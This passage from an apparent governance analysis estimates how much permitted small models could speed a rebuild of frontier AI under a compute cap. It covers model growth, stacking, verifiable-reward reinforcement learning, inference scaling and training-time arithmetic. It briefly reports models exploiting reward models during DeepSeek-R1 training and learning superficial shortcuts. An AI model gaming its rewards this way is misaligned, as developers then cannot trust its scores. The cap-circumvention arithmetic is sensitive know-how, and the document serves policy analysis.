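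*Upcycling* turns an ordinary, or dense, model into a mixture of experts. The builder copies a block of each layer several times to make the experts and adds a small new network that chooses which experts handle each token. The total number of parameters can grow greatly while the number used per token grows little. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, about as many as a large permitted model might have in total. But the experts start out as copies and still have to learn to differ. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025) finds diminishing returns from other ways of reusing a model and cites earlier experiments by the same authors in which upcycling showed much the same pattern.

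### Damaging the old model on purpose

Keeping the old model's behaviour intact turns out to be unnecessary. Mallik and colleagues use a method called *shrink-zero-perturb*:

new weights = 0.4 × (old weights, padded with zeros) + random noise

In the network above, the incoming weights 3 and 1 become 1.2, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the outgoing weights become 0.2, 1.6, 0 and 0. Before any noise is added, the output for an input of 2 falls from 11 to 1.76. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 divided by the square root of the network's width, so it is small in a wide network.

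Padding with zeros keeps the old network's structure, but a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no updates, so the formula adds noise to let the new neurons start learning. Shrinking the old weights stops the old neurons from dominating the new ones. When Mallik and colleagues grew a model from 32 million to 286 million parameters, the final loss was 2.76 without noise and 2.46 with it. Shrinking worked best with a factor of 0.2 to 0.4.

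The grown models regained the original's loss within a few training steps. Shrink-zero-perturb also beat HyperCloning at every point measured, but its lead nearly disappeared. For a model grown from 77 million to 287 million parameters, the gap in loss fell from 1.04 early in training to 0.02 at the end. This pattern is common with methods that improve the starting point. *Warmstarting for Scaling Language Models* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2024), a smaller forerunner of this work, found that grown models learned faster but did not consistently finish with a lower loss.

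### How far one step can go

The 2026 experiments are the most direct evidence on how much growth is useful. They covered models of 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. All the models had eight layers, so growth added only width. The 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 0.4 to 4.4 points higher on six benchmarks when grown than when trained from scratch. That comparison used one run of each kind, and most of the scores were near or below chance.

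The main result is an upper bound on the growth factor. Above this bound, a grown model does no better than one that starts from random weights and gets the same amount of training. To find the bound, Mallik and colleagues grew several smaller models to the same target size, compared their losses at equal computation and fitted a curve. The table shows the bound for a target model of 287 million parameters, with the computation given in the first column as tokens per parameter of the target model.

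| Computation, as tokens per parameter | Bound if the small model is free | Bound if its training counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 8.1 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 15.2 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 17.6 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 20.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

The bound shrinks as training goes on. When the small model's own training is included, the bound falls to 1 near the end of the run, which means growing the model saved nothing. The middle column is the relevant one for a rebuilder who already has a permitted model.

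The figures in both columns are imprecise. The experiments had only four model sizes below this target, so each curve rests on at most five points. When the team repeated the fit on resampled data, the final bound in the middle column was 4.2, give or take 2.2. The sudden drop in the last column may also be partly due to the training schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each update, towards the end of training, and the loss then falls quickly. Here the team did so over the last fifth of each run. A grown model that had already spent part of its computation on the smaller one might not have reached that stage.

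The advice is to double the model's size if there is only one chance to get it right, and to expect gains mainly at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer. The bound on the growth factor seemed to depend on the ratio between the two sizes, not the sizes themselves. If that holds for much larger models, growing a 10-billion-parameter model into a trillion-parameter one in a single step would save nothing. That is a factor of 100, which is eight times the highest bound in the table and more than twenty times the bound at the end of training. The old weights would fill so little of the new network that the network would start out almost random.

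### The sunk-compute argument

A simpler argument also suggests that old weights are worth little. It comes from Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), a theoretical essay by Matthew Barnett. The essay treats a trained model as a store of past computation, part of which a developer can carry over into the next model:

effective compute = new compute + α × (effective compute of the previous model)

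Here α is the share that survives the transfer. Even if all of it survives, the benefit is small when compute budgets grow quickly, because the previous model's compute is a small part of the total. If compute grows r-fold with each new model, the compute multiplier approaches r ÷ (r − 1). The multiplier is about 1.3 at the growth rate Epoch AI used for recent training runs, 4.2-fold a year. It would be about 4 if compute grew only 1.3-fold a year.

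A long agreement would slow the growth of permitted models, and recycling would help with each new one. A rebuild, however, would be one very large jump, and recycling would save little of the work. If the frontier run needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the permitted model used 10^24, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, the permitted model contains 0.2 per cent of the computation required. Even a perfect transfer would then give a multiplier of only 1.002. Starting from DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would raise the multiplier to 1.008. To save a tenth of the work, a surviving model would need to have been trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

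Experiments with stacking seem to contradict this. Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, trained a small model on 10 billion tokens, stacked four copies of it to make a 7-billion-parameter model, and continued training. The stacked model reached the same loss after the equivalent of 194 billion tokens as a model of the same size trained from scratch reached after 300 billion. The 194 billion includes the small model's training, which took 0.8 per cent as much compute as training from scratch.

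Du and colleagues report a speedup of 54.6 per cent (300 ÷ 194 − 1), which is a compute multiplier of 1.55, or a saving of 35 per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) write in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that grown models need about 50 per cent less compute, and that the small model uses 1 per cent of the total. They appear to have mistaken the speedup for a saving.

Pistillo and Villalobos also collected results from other growth methods, which saved 20 to 76 per cent of training compute (multipliers of about 1.25 to 4.2). The highest saving was on DeiT-B, an image-recognition model. The same method saved 60 per cent on a small GPT model and 39 per cent on BERT, an early language model. Another method, near the bottom of the range, saved 22.5 per cent on GPT-2 Medium. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of what growth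 methods would save in a frontier run.

Even a saving of 35 per cent is about forty times the compute used to train the small model, so the sunk-compute argument can't set a strict ceiling on the saving. The argument treats the small model as work already done, but in these experiments it seems to have served as a good starting point. A small model trained on just a billion tokens sped up the larger one's training considerably, while stacking untrained layers gave no benefit. Du and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why stacking works.

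Part of the answer may be that loss falls slowly late in training. According to the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to ordinary training runs, a 7-billion-parameter model's loss falls only from about 2.00 to 1.97 between 194 and 300 billion tokens. A head start that still lowers the loss by about 0.03 at 194 billion tokens would therefore save about a third of the run.

A rebuilder would not need a permitted model to get this saving. Du and colleagues fitted a rule for how long to train the small model before stacking. Extended far beyond their data, to a trillion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the rule suggests training a 250-billion-parameter model on about 140 billion tokens. That would take roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4 per cent of the full run. A state with 100,000 H100s could do this in a little over half an hour at the speed the MIRI drafters assume, so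 downloading a permitted model instead would save it little time.

### Why permitted models make poor starting points

Stacking appears to keep its advantage for much longer than widening does. Du and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter stacked model on up to 750 billion tokens. The saving was 35 per cent at 400 billion tokens and still 24 per cent at 700 billion, or about 1,700 tokens per parameter. Their best widening method was 0.7 per cent slower than ordinary training. Samragh and colleagues had better results with widening, but they did not count the compute used to train the small models, and those models had far more training to begin with. Whether a model is made deeper or wider therefore probably explains much of the disagreement between the stacking results and those of Mallik and colleagues.

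The stacking results may still be too favourable. Du and colleagues' long runs ended when more urgent jobs took over the chips, before the learning rate had finished falling. In experiments by Mallik and colleagues, models grown with Net2Net lost their lead to models trained from scratch by the end of the learning-rate decay.

A rebuilder could not rely on depth alone. Growing a 10-billion-parameter model with 40 layers to a trillion parameters this way would require 4,000 layers, and the model would be extremely slow because layers have to run one after another. Most of the growth would have to come from width or additional experts, for which the evidence is weaker.

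Permitted models have another drawback, which is that their developers trained them for so long. Liew and Kato carried out more than 450 runs starting from models of 15 million to a billion parameters. They varied both the tokens used to train the original model (D₁) and those used after growth or a change of data (D₂), and fitted this formula:

loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × ln D₁) + E

A, E and the three α's are positive constants. More training of the original model lowers the loss at the start of the second stage. It also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each additional token helps less. The models trained longest had larger gradients in the second stage, which suggests that their weights had become hard to change smoothly.

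The constants differ between experiments, but the paper gives 10^17 tokens as an example of where the exponent would reach zero. The exponent would then be proportional to 17 − log₁₀ D₁, which is 7 for a model trained on 10 billion tokens and 4 for one trained on 10 trillion. The second model would start ahead but improve much more slowly.

Liew and Kato stacked a model of half a billion parameters to make one of a billion. The grown model did better than one trained from scratch when training after stacking was brief. With more tokens, the model trained from scratch overtook it, even though the comparison did not count the grown model's earlier training.

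Du and colleagues grew their 7-billion-parameter model from a small model trained on only about six tokens per parameter. Recent small models have typically been trained on around 400, which makes them better teachers but less suitable for growing. For a larger model the size of Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the stacking rule puts the small model's stopping point at only 6.6 billion tokens.

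### Doubling seven times

If a model can't grow by a factor of 100 in one step, a builder might take several. Going from 10 billion to a trillion parameters takes 6.6 doublings, or nearly seven steps. The model has to train after each step, because copying the same weights repeatedly without training amounts to a single large step.

Training the intermediate models takes a lot of compute. Suppose we ignore the compute already used to train the 10-billion-parameter model, and each later model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter. A model half the size of another then needs a quarter as much compute, and one a quarter of the size needs a sixteenth. If every model trains on the same number of tokens instead, the fractions are a half and a quarter.

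| Training at each size | Added cost of intermediate models | Saving needed at every step to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokens per parameter | 33% | 25% |
| Same total tokens | 98% | 50% |

If every step saved 25 per cent, the chain would still cost as much as training the final model directly. Stacking has saved more than that in a single step, but it started from a small model with very little training, and a builder who starts that way doesn't need a chain of seven.

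Doing the early steps in advance would not help much either. If each model is trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, the last two models in the chain account for 94 per cent of its computation. At 20 tokens per parameter, the first three would each fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but together they account for less than half a per cent of the total.

Shorter intermediate runs would reduce the compute needed, but the little evidence on repeated growth is discouraging. Du and colleagues grew a 6-layer model to 24 layers, either in one step or by way of 12 layers. After 100 billion tokens, average accuracy was 2.4 points higher with the single step. Mallik and colleagues leave repeated growth to future work.

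### From seven billion parameters to a trillion

The largest model in these comparisons has 7 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would be about 140 times larger. In 2024 Du and colleagues knew of only one large language model, FLM-101B, that had been grown to speed up training, and its developers had not trained a second model from scratch for comparison. The comparisons measured loss and fairly simple benchmarks, so they don't show whether a grown model would respond as well to the reinforcement learning that gives frontier models much of their ability on long tasks.

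It is also unclear how the limits on training length apply to a frontier model. A dense model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens has only 10 tokens per parameter, well within the range where Mallik and colleagues found gains. Kimi K2, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, trained on about 15 tokens per parameter but about 480 per active parameter. If the ratio of tokens to active parameters is what matters, growth would probably help such a model much less.

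A grown model also normally inherits the original's layer structure and its way of dividing text into tokens. Epoch AI argues that older designs may learn more slowly, so recycling weights over several generations could leave a developer worse off than starting again. This problem would grow during a long agreement if research on better designs continued. Ten years from now, a developer could still use a 2026 model as a teacher for a network of any design, but could copy its weights only into a network of similar design.

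## Climbing past the teacher with checkable answers

Copying a permitted model's predictions, text or weights does not by itself give a new model abilities that the old one lacked. A test that separates right answers from wrong ones can, because it adds information the model did not have. Developers use such tests in a loop:

1. The model makes many attempts at each problem.
2. A *verifier*, which is a program or another model, marks each attempt right or wrong.
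3. Training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.
4. The improved model tries again, often on harder problems.

Reinforcement learning that uses the marks as rewards is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The verifier can be far simpler than the model. A test suite can reject a faulty program, and a few lines of code can compare a number with an answer key. A cap on AI models would leave these tools in place.

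### Learning from rare successes

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem and makes 64 independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95^64, or about 4 per cent, so the model finds at least one right answer about 96 per cent of the time. On average, about three of the 64 attempts are right. The model can then train on the attempts that the verifier marks as correct, which are far better than its usual output.

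That calculation assumes that the model has the same 5 per cent chance of solving every problem. A model that always solved one problem in 20 and never solved the rest would also average 5 per cent, but 64 attempts at each problem would still solve only one in 20. Real models fall between these extremes, because every attempt comes from the same network with the same gaps. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that was right in 6.4 per cent of its attempts at a set of puzzles. With 64 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 18 per cent of them, whereas it would have solved over 98 per cent if they had all been equally hard for it.

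The most common training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem with one another:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

If one attempt in 16 is right, the right attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.3. Training then raises the probability of the right attempt and slightly lowers that of the others. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens to 44 per cent of groups when the success rate is 5 per cent, and to 98 per cent when it is one in a thousand. The loop therefore works best on problems the model already solves sometimes.

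### From Go to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early success was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations. Its network was then trained to predict both the move the search favoured and the game's eventual winner, which improved the next search. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

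In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar loop to language models in a method called STaR. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

DeepSeek then ran the loop on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, also describes R1-Zero, a version trained without worked examples in post-training. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Simple rules checked the answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Epoch AI instead reports a rise from 10 to 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. Part of the later rise came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of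 an attempt to 65,536 tokens. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and increasingly checked and revised its own work.

Epoch AI estimates that this training took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training the base model. That would be roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the MIRI draft's limit for a post-training run.

R1-Zero also had a strong starting point. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have inherited some ability from a frontier model before the loop began.

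### The same training on small models

DeepSeek first tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and made no use of the extra reasoning. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, did improve, so size was not the only factor. It scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 training steps, while the version with Alibaba's post-training scored 7.9 per cent. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before the first reasoning models and so could not have been trained on their solutions.

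Learning from a stronger model still worked much better. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 47.0 per cent, while the same base model trained on R1's solutions reached 72.6 per cent. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) makes a similar comparison, using only a small set of R1's solutions to past AIME problems. A rebuilder without a frontier teacher would have to use reinforcement learning, which is slower, at least for problems that no surviving archive covers.

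The loop works well on small models that have already learned from a frontier model. For *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Nvidia trained R1's smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 136,000 problems. Average single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. When progress stalled, which happened several times, the team restarted the optimiser from a recent version of the model. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that another group took a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on distilled data to 39.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 28.9 for R1's smallest student.

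Nvidia's training took about 16,000 H100-hours. At the chip speed assumed in MIRI's draft, this is at most 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the draft's limit for post-training. Someone with the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could repeat it in about six weeks. But larger models had helped select the training problems as well as produce the starting weights. Nvidia kept a science problem only if GPT-4o judged that R1's answer matched the published solution.

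Additional computation brings diminishing returns. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines a formula that Khatri and colleagues proposed for the score after C units of training computation:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

M is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Most runs end before the ceiling is apparent. In that range, each doubling of computation adds about the same number of points, so each further point takes more computation than the last. Forecasts from such curves were reliable up to twice the computation in mathematics, but less reliable in programming and planning.

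A rebuilder could also run short of good problems. In *self-play*, models write problems as well as solve them. Absolute Zero (2025) has a single model write programming tasks and then attempt them, and running the code determines which answers are right. *CPMobius* (2026), which divides the work between a coach and a player, warns that methods of this kind are sensitive to badly designed rewards and can collapse or become repetitive. A model rewarded on its own problems may settle on a narrow set that easily earn rewards. Go does not have this difficulty because its rules are fixed and a stronger player automatically provides a harder opponent.

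### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether the loop teaches a model anything new. Much of the argument concerns *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, pass@1 should rise but pass@k at large k should hardly change.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy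 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell.

The original model could solve almost every AIME problem that the trained model could, and it gave high probability to the trained model's solutions on the problems tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made the model favour solutions it could already produce and lose some others. Distillation from R1, by contrast, raised the student's pass@k at every k. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion with 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts.

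One objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and by that standard the trained models led at every k. But luck can't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also found the same pass@k pattern in programming, where a wrong program will hardly ever pass every test.

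An overall score can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the original model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. On this evidence, the loop teaches the model new things but also damages what it could already do if it runs too long on problems the model has mastered.

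Longer training has produced mixed results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a long run, ProRL, that kept expanding what the model could solve on some difficult programming problems and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. Results also depend on the earlier stages of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the researchers first trained the same model on worked examples, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

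Tasks that require tools look more promising. Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that the trained model's lead grew with more attempts, but only on tasks where it had to gather information in several dependent steps. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than the original model did with 16. Sixteen attempts is a limited test, since Yue and colleagues' original models sometimes needed hundreds to overtake the trained ones.

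### How sharper steps become new abilities

Some of the disagreement disappears when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that improvements compound over a long task, just as errors do. If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 80 per cent, it will complete the task about once in nine attempts. Before training, the model could already do each step some of the time, but for most practical purposes it couldn't do the whole task.

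Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested where this works in controlled experiments, reported in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning afterwards never improved pass@128 on problems in that range. When the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points, and the gains extended to harder problems, including some with 15 to 20 operations.

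Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model could apply its skills to problems in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to produce this transfer when the new setting had made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pre-training data, but worked once it made up 1 per cent.

Qu's puzzles show the same limit more starkly. Each puzzle starts with five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The model has to apply two to four operations in a row, using both kinds. Qu taught three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to perform each operation almost perfectly, without showing them any mixed sequences. None solved any test puzzle in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning left two of them at zero. The third rose to 48 per cent. That model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training puzzles at least once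 before reinforcement learning began.

A few examples made a large difference. After Qu showed the 1.7-billion-parameter model 100 worked sequences, its accuracy was 6.4 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45 per cent. With 300 sequences, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 75 to 99 per cent.

The result was similar on real mathematics problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. In a second version, they looked for problems just inside or outside each model's reach, had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of them, and trained the small model on these solutions before applying reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this procedure, average pass@256 had risen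 by 9.8 points.

Whether an ability that appears once in 256 attempts counts as new matters little to a rebuilder, because making it reliable is a large practical gain, and nobody disputes that the loop can do that. The more serious limit is that a small seed model will never succeed at many of the tasks that set frontier models apart, so the loop will have nothing to reward. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that saved solutions from deleted frontier models could be much more useful than their number implies, since about 60 well-chosen examples were enough for a model to start solving new problems. The results also suggest that it matters which small models survive. A model that learned from a frontier teacher already produces some good solutions to hard problems, whereas one trained from scratch under the cap might produce none.

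### Where no program can mark the answer

Mathematics and programming suit the loop because checks are easy to run and hard to fool. Business plans, legal arguments and choices of research direction have no comparable test. Developers can train a *reward model* to predict which answers people would prefer, but the model under training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* reports this problem with rewards for helpfulness. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them encouraged the model to exploit them.

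R1's scores show how uneven the benefits were. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, but R1 had far more reinforcement learning.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |

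R1 improved much less at software repair than at competition programming, even though software repair is also checkable. DeepSeek explains that it had not applied much reinforcement learning to such tasks because each test took so long to run. Developers have since built large collections of simulated software for this kind of practice, so R1's gap is not a fixed limit. Learning from long tasks still takes a lot of computation, because a model may work for hours and receive only one mark at the end.

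It is unclear how far reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over to other work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on worked solutions. But it also cites evidence that reasoning learned this way helped much less with general questions than with checkable ones. On some optimisation problems, models improved by learning superficial shortcuts.

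A language model can grade answers that no simple program can. DeepSeek reports that it does this fairly well when it has a short reference answer to compare with, but less well for long or open-ended writing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A rebuilder would have only permitted models as judges, and those are weak at assessing difficult work.

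Some researchers train models without an outside judge. *G-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to open-ended writing, describes methods that take rewards from the model's own probabilities or internal signals. These methods can make a model more consistent, but as with unverified synthetic text, nothing outside the model corrects its confident errors.

### Spending computation at use instead of in training

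A permitted model can also do better without further training if it uses more computation to answer, either by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing among them. In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that, for a typical technique, using 10 to 100 times more computation to answer could make up for about ten times less in training.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the same rate in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, based partly on their work, and newer data are consistent with it. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. To score 70 per cent, models trained on about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained on 10^25 needed 111,000. The models with less training compute therefore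 needed about 14 times as many tokens, although he gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate what several techniques might achieve together, and give a separate figure for mathematics and programming.

| Estimate | Increase in computation at use | Reduction in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, one technique | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
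| Ruiloba Portilla, from token counts | 14 times | 10 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and code | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row is so much larger because a verifier can pick out one good solution among very many failures. A frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times the MIRI draft's upper limit. Taken literally, the table suggests that a model at the limit could match a frontier model on checkable problems but not on most others.

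Even then, it would take a lot of compute. A 10-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. Repeating that 100,000 to a million times would take 6 to 56 H100-hours per problem at the drafters' assumed speed. A government might use that much compute for an important proof or a security flaw, but not for everyday work.

The exchange also has firm limits. Epoch AI says it usually works over only a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every period he examined, though newer models could use more tokens before this happened. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Extra tokens help a small model least on the tasks where it is furthest behind. He compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which had nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a hard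 test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. The smaller one gained more on an easier test of customer-service tasks.

### Training on a model's best work

Inference can also produce training data. A developer runs a model at length, keeps the improved answers and trains a model to give them directly. The process can then be repeated with the new model. Researchers call this *iterated distillation and amplification*, and AlphaGo Zero's training used search in much the same way. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes this use of inference from serving customers, because the effects on governance depend on which of the two grows.

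As this table shows, small models distilled from R1 can be much more accurate on AIME 2024 with the most common answer from 64 attempts than with a single attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| R1 student, 7B | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| R1 student, 32B | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter student with voting beats a single answer from R1, which scores 79.8 per cent. A rebuilder could therefore use a small permitted model to produce answers as good as its deleted teacher's, at least for problems of this kind. Voting with the student uses about 12 times as much computation as the single R1 answer if the answers are equally long. GPT-4o gains little from voting because its answers are so rarely right.

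The gain from each round should shrink. Once a model's first answer is as good as the vote among many of its answers, more voting adds nothing, and the developer needs harder problems or a better search method. DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaGo Zero's search more closely but gave up. One obstacle was that the possible continuations of a text multiply far faster than the possible moves in Go. DeepSeek also struggled to train a network to evaluate half-finished solutions.

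Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for the loop are in place. Small models are already cheap to run, and he estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' index falls about 73-fold a year. But he could not tell from public data whether any company had closed the loop.

In a rebuild, the small model's checked solutions would mainly help prepare a larger model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand worked examples before its main reinforcement learning, and a permitted model could supply similar examples in large numbers. The larger model would then succeed often enough to begin learning from its own attempts, including attempts at problems the small model never solved. It would need pre-training before it was trained on the examples, and reinforcement learning afterwards to improve beyond what those examples allow.

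## How much time small models would save

Training is only one stage of a rebuild. Before it starts, the builder has to assemble a team, code, data and chips. Rebuild time T is therefore:

T = preparation + chip acquisition + C ÷ (m × R)

C is the FLOP needed to train the frontier model from scratch, and m is the compute multiplier that permitted models provide. R is the speed the builder's chips achieve in practice, which equals the number of chips times the top speed of each times the share of that speed a real run reaches (*utilisation*).

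The multiplier shortens only the training. If preparation takes six months and training takes five, the rebuild would still take six months even if the multiplier cut training time to zero.

### Training time for different numbers of chips

An H100's top speed is about 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, it achieves about 400 trillion. The MIRI drafters assume about 2.5 times that speed, based on faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation.

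The table uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP for C, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025. The times are illustrative calculations, not published estimates, and cover only training.

| H100s | No help (m = 1) | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,500 years | 1,250 years | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 20 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 2 years | 146 days |
| 100,000 | 146 days | 73 days | 15 days |
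| 1,000,000 | 15 days | 7 days | 1.5 days |

A tenfold multiplier has the same effect as ten times the chips, but most of the measured multipliers are below 3. The number of chips varies far more between builders. A state with 100,000 H100s has over 6,000 times as many as someone with the 16 that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

C is also uncertain, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute and frontier runs have probably grown since 2025. If they grew 4.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI used for recent runs, the largest would now be around 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Training on 100,000 H100s would then take 20 months without small models, 10 months with m = 2 and two months with m = 10.

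Better methods, by contrast, lower C, because a rebuilder needs only as much computation as the methods known at the time require. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, as the MIRI drafters assume, a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^26 a year later. That year of research would save more than doubling the multiplier would.

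### Why the savings overlap

Rawat and colleagues' early distillation gave a multiplier of 1.4, and Du and colleagues' stacking gave 1.55. Using rewritten text instead of filtered human text may give a multiplier of 1.5 to 3. The product of these multipliers is 3.3 to 6.5, but a rebuilder should not expect that much.

One reason is that two methods can save the same work. Suppose a full run takes 100 units of computation, and the first 30 bring the student to the small model's level. Distillation alone halves those 30 units, so the run takes 85 and the multiplier is 1.18. Growing the small model instead cuts the 30 units to 10, so the run takes 80 and the multiplier is 1.25. Multiplying the two gives 1.47, or a run of 68 units, which is impossible because it would save 32 units from a stage that takes only 30. If each method works equally well on whatever the other leaves, the combined run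 takes 75 units, a multiplier of 1.33. If both methods teach the student the same things, using both saves no more than growing the small model alone.

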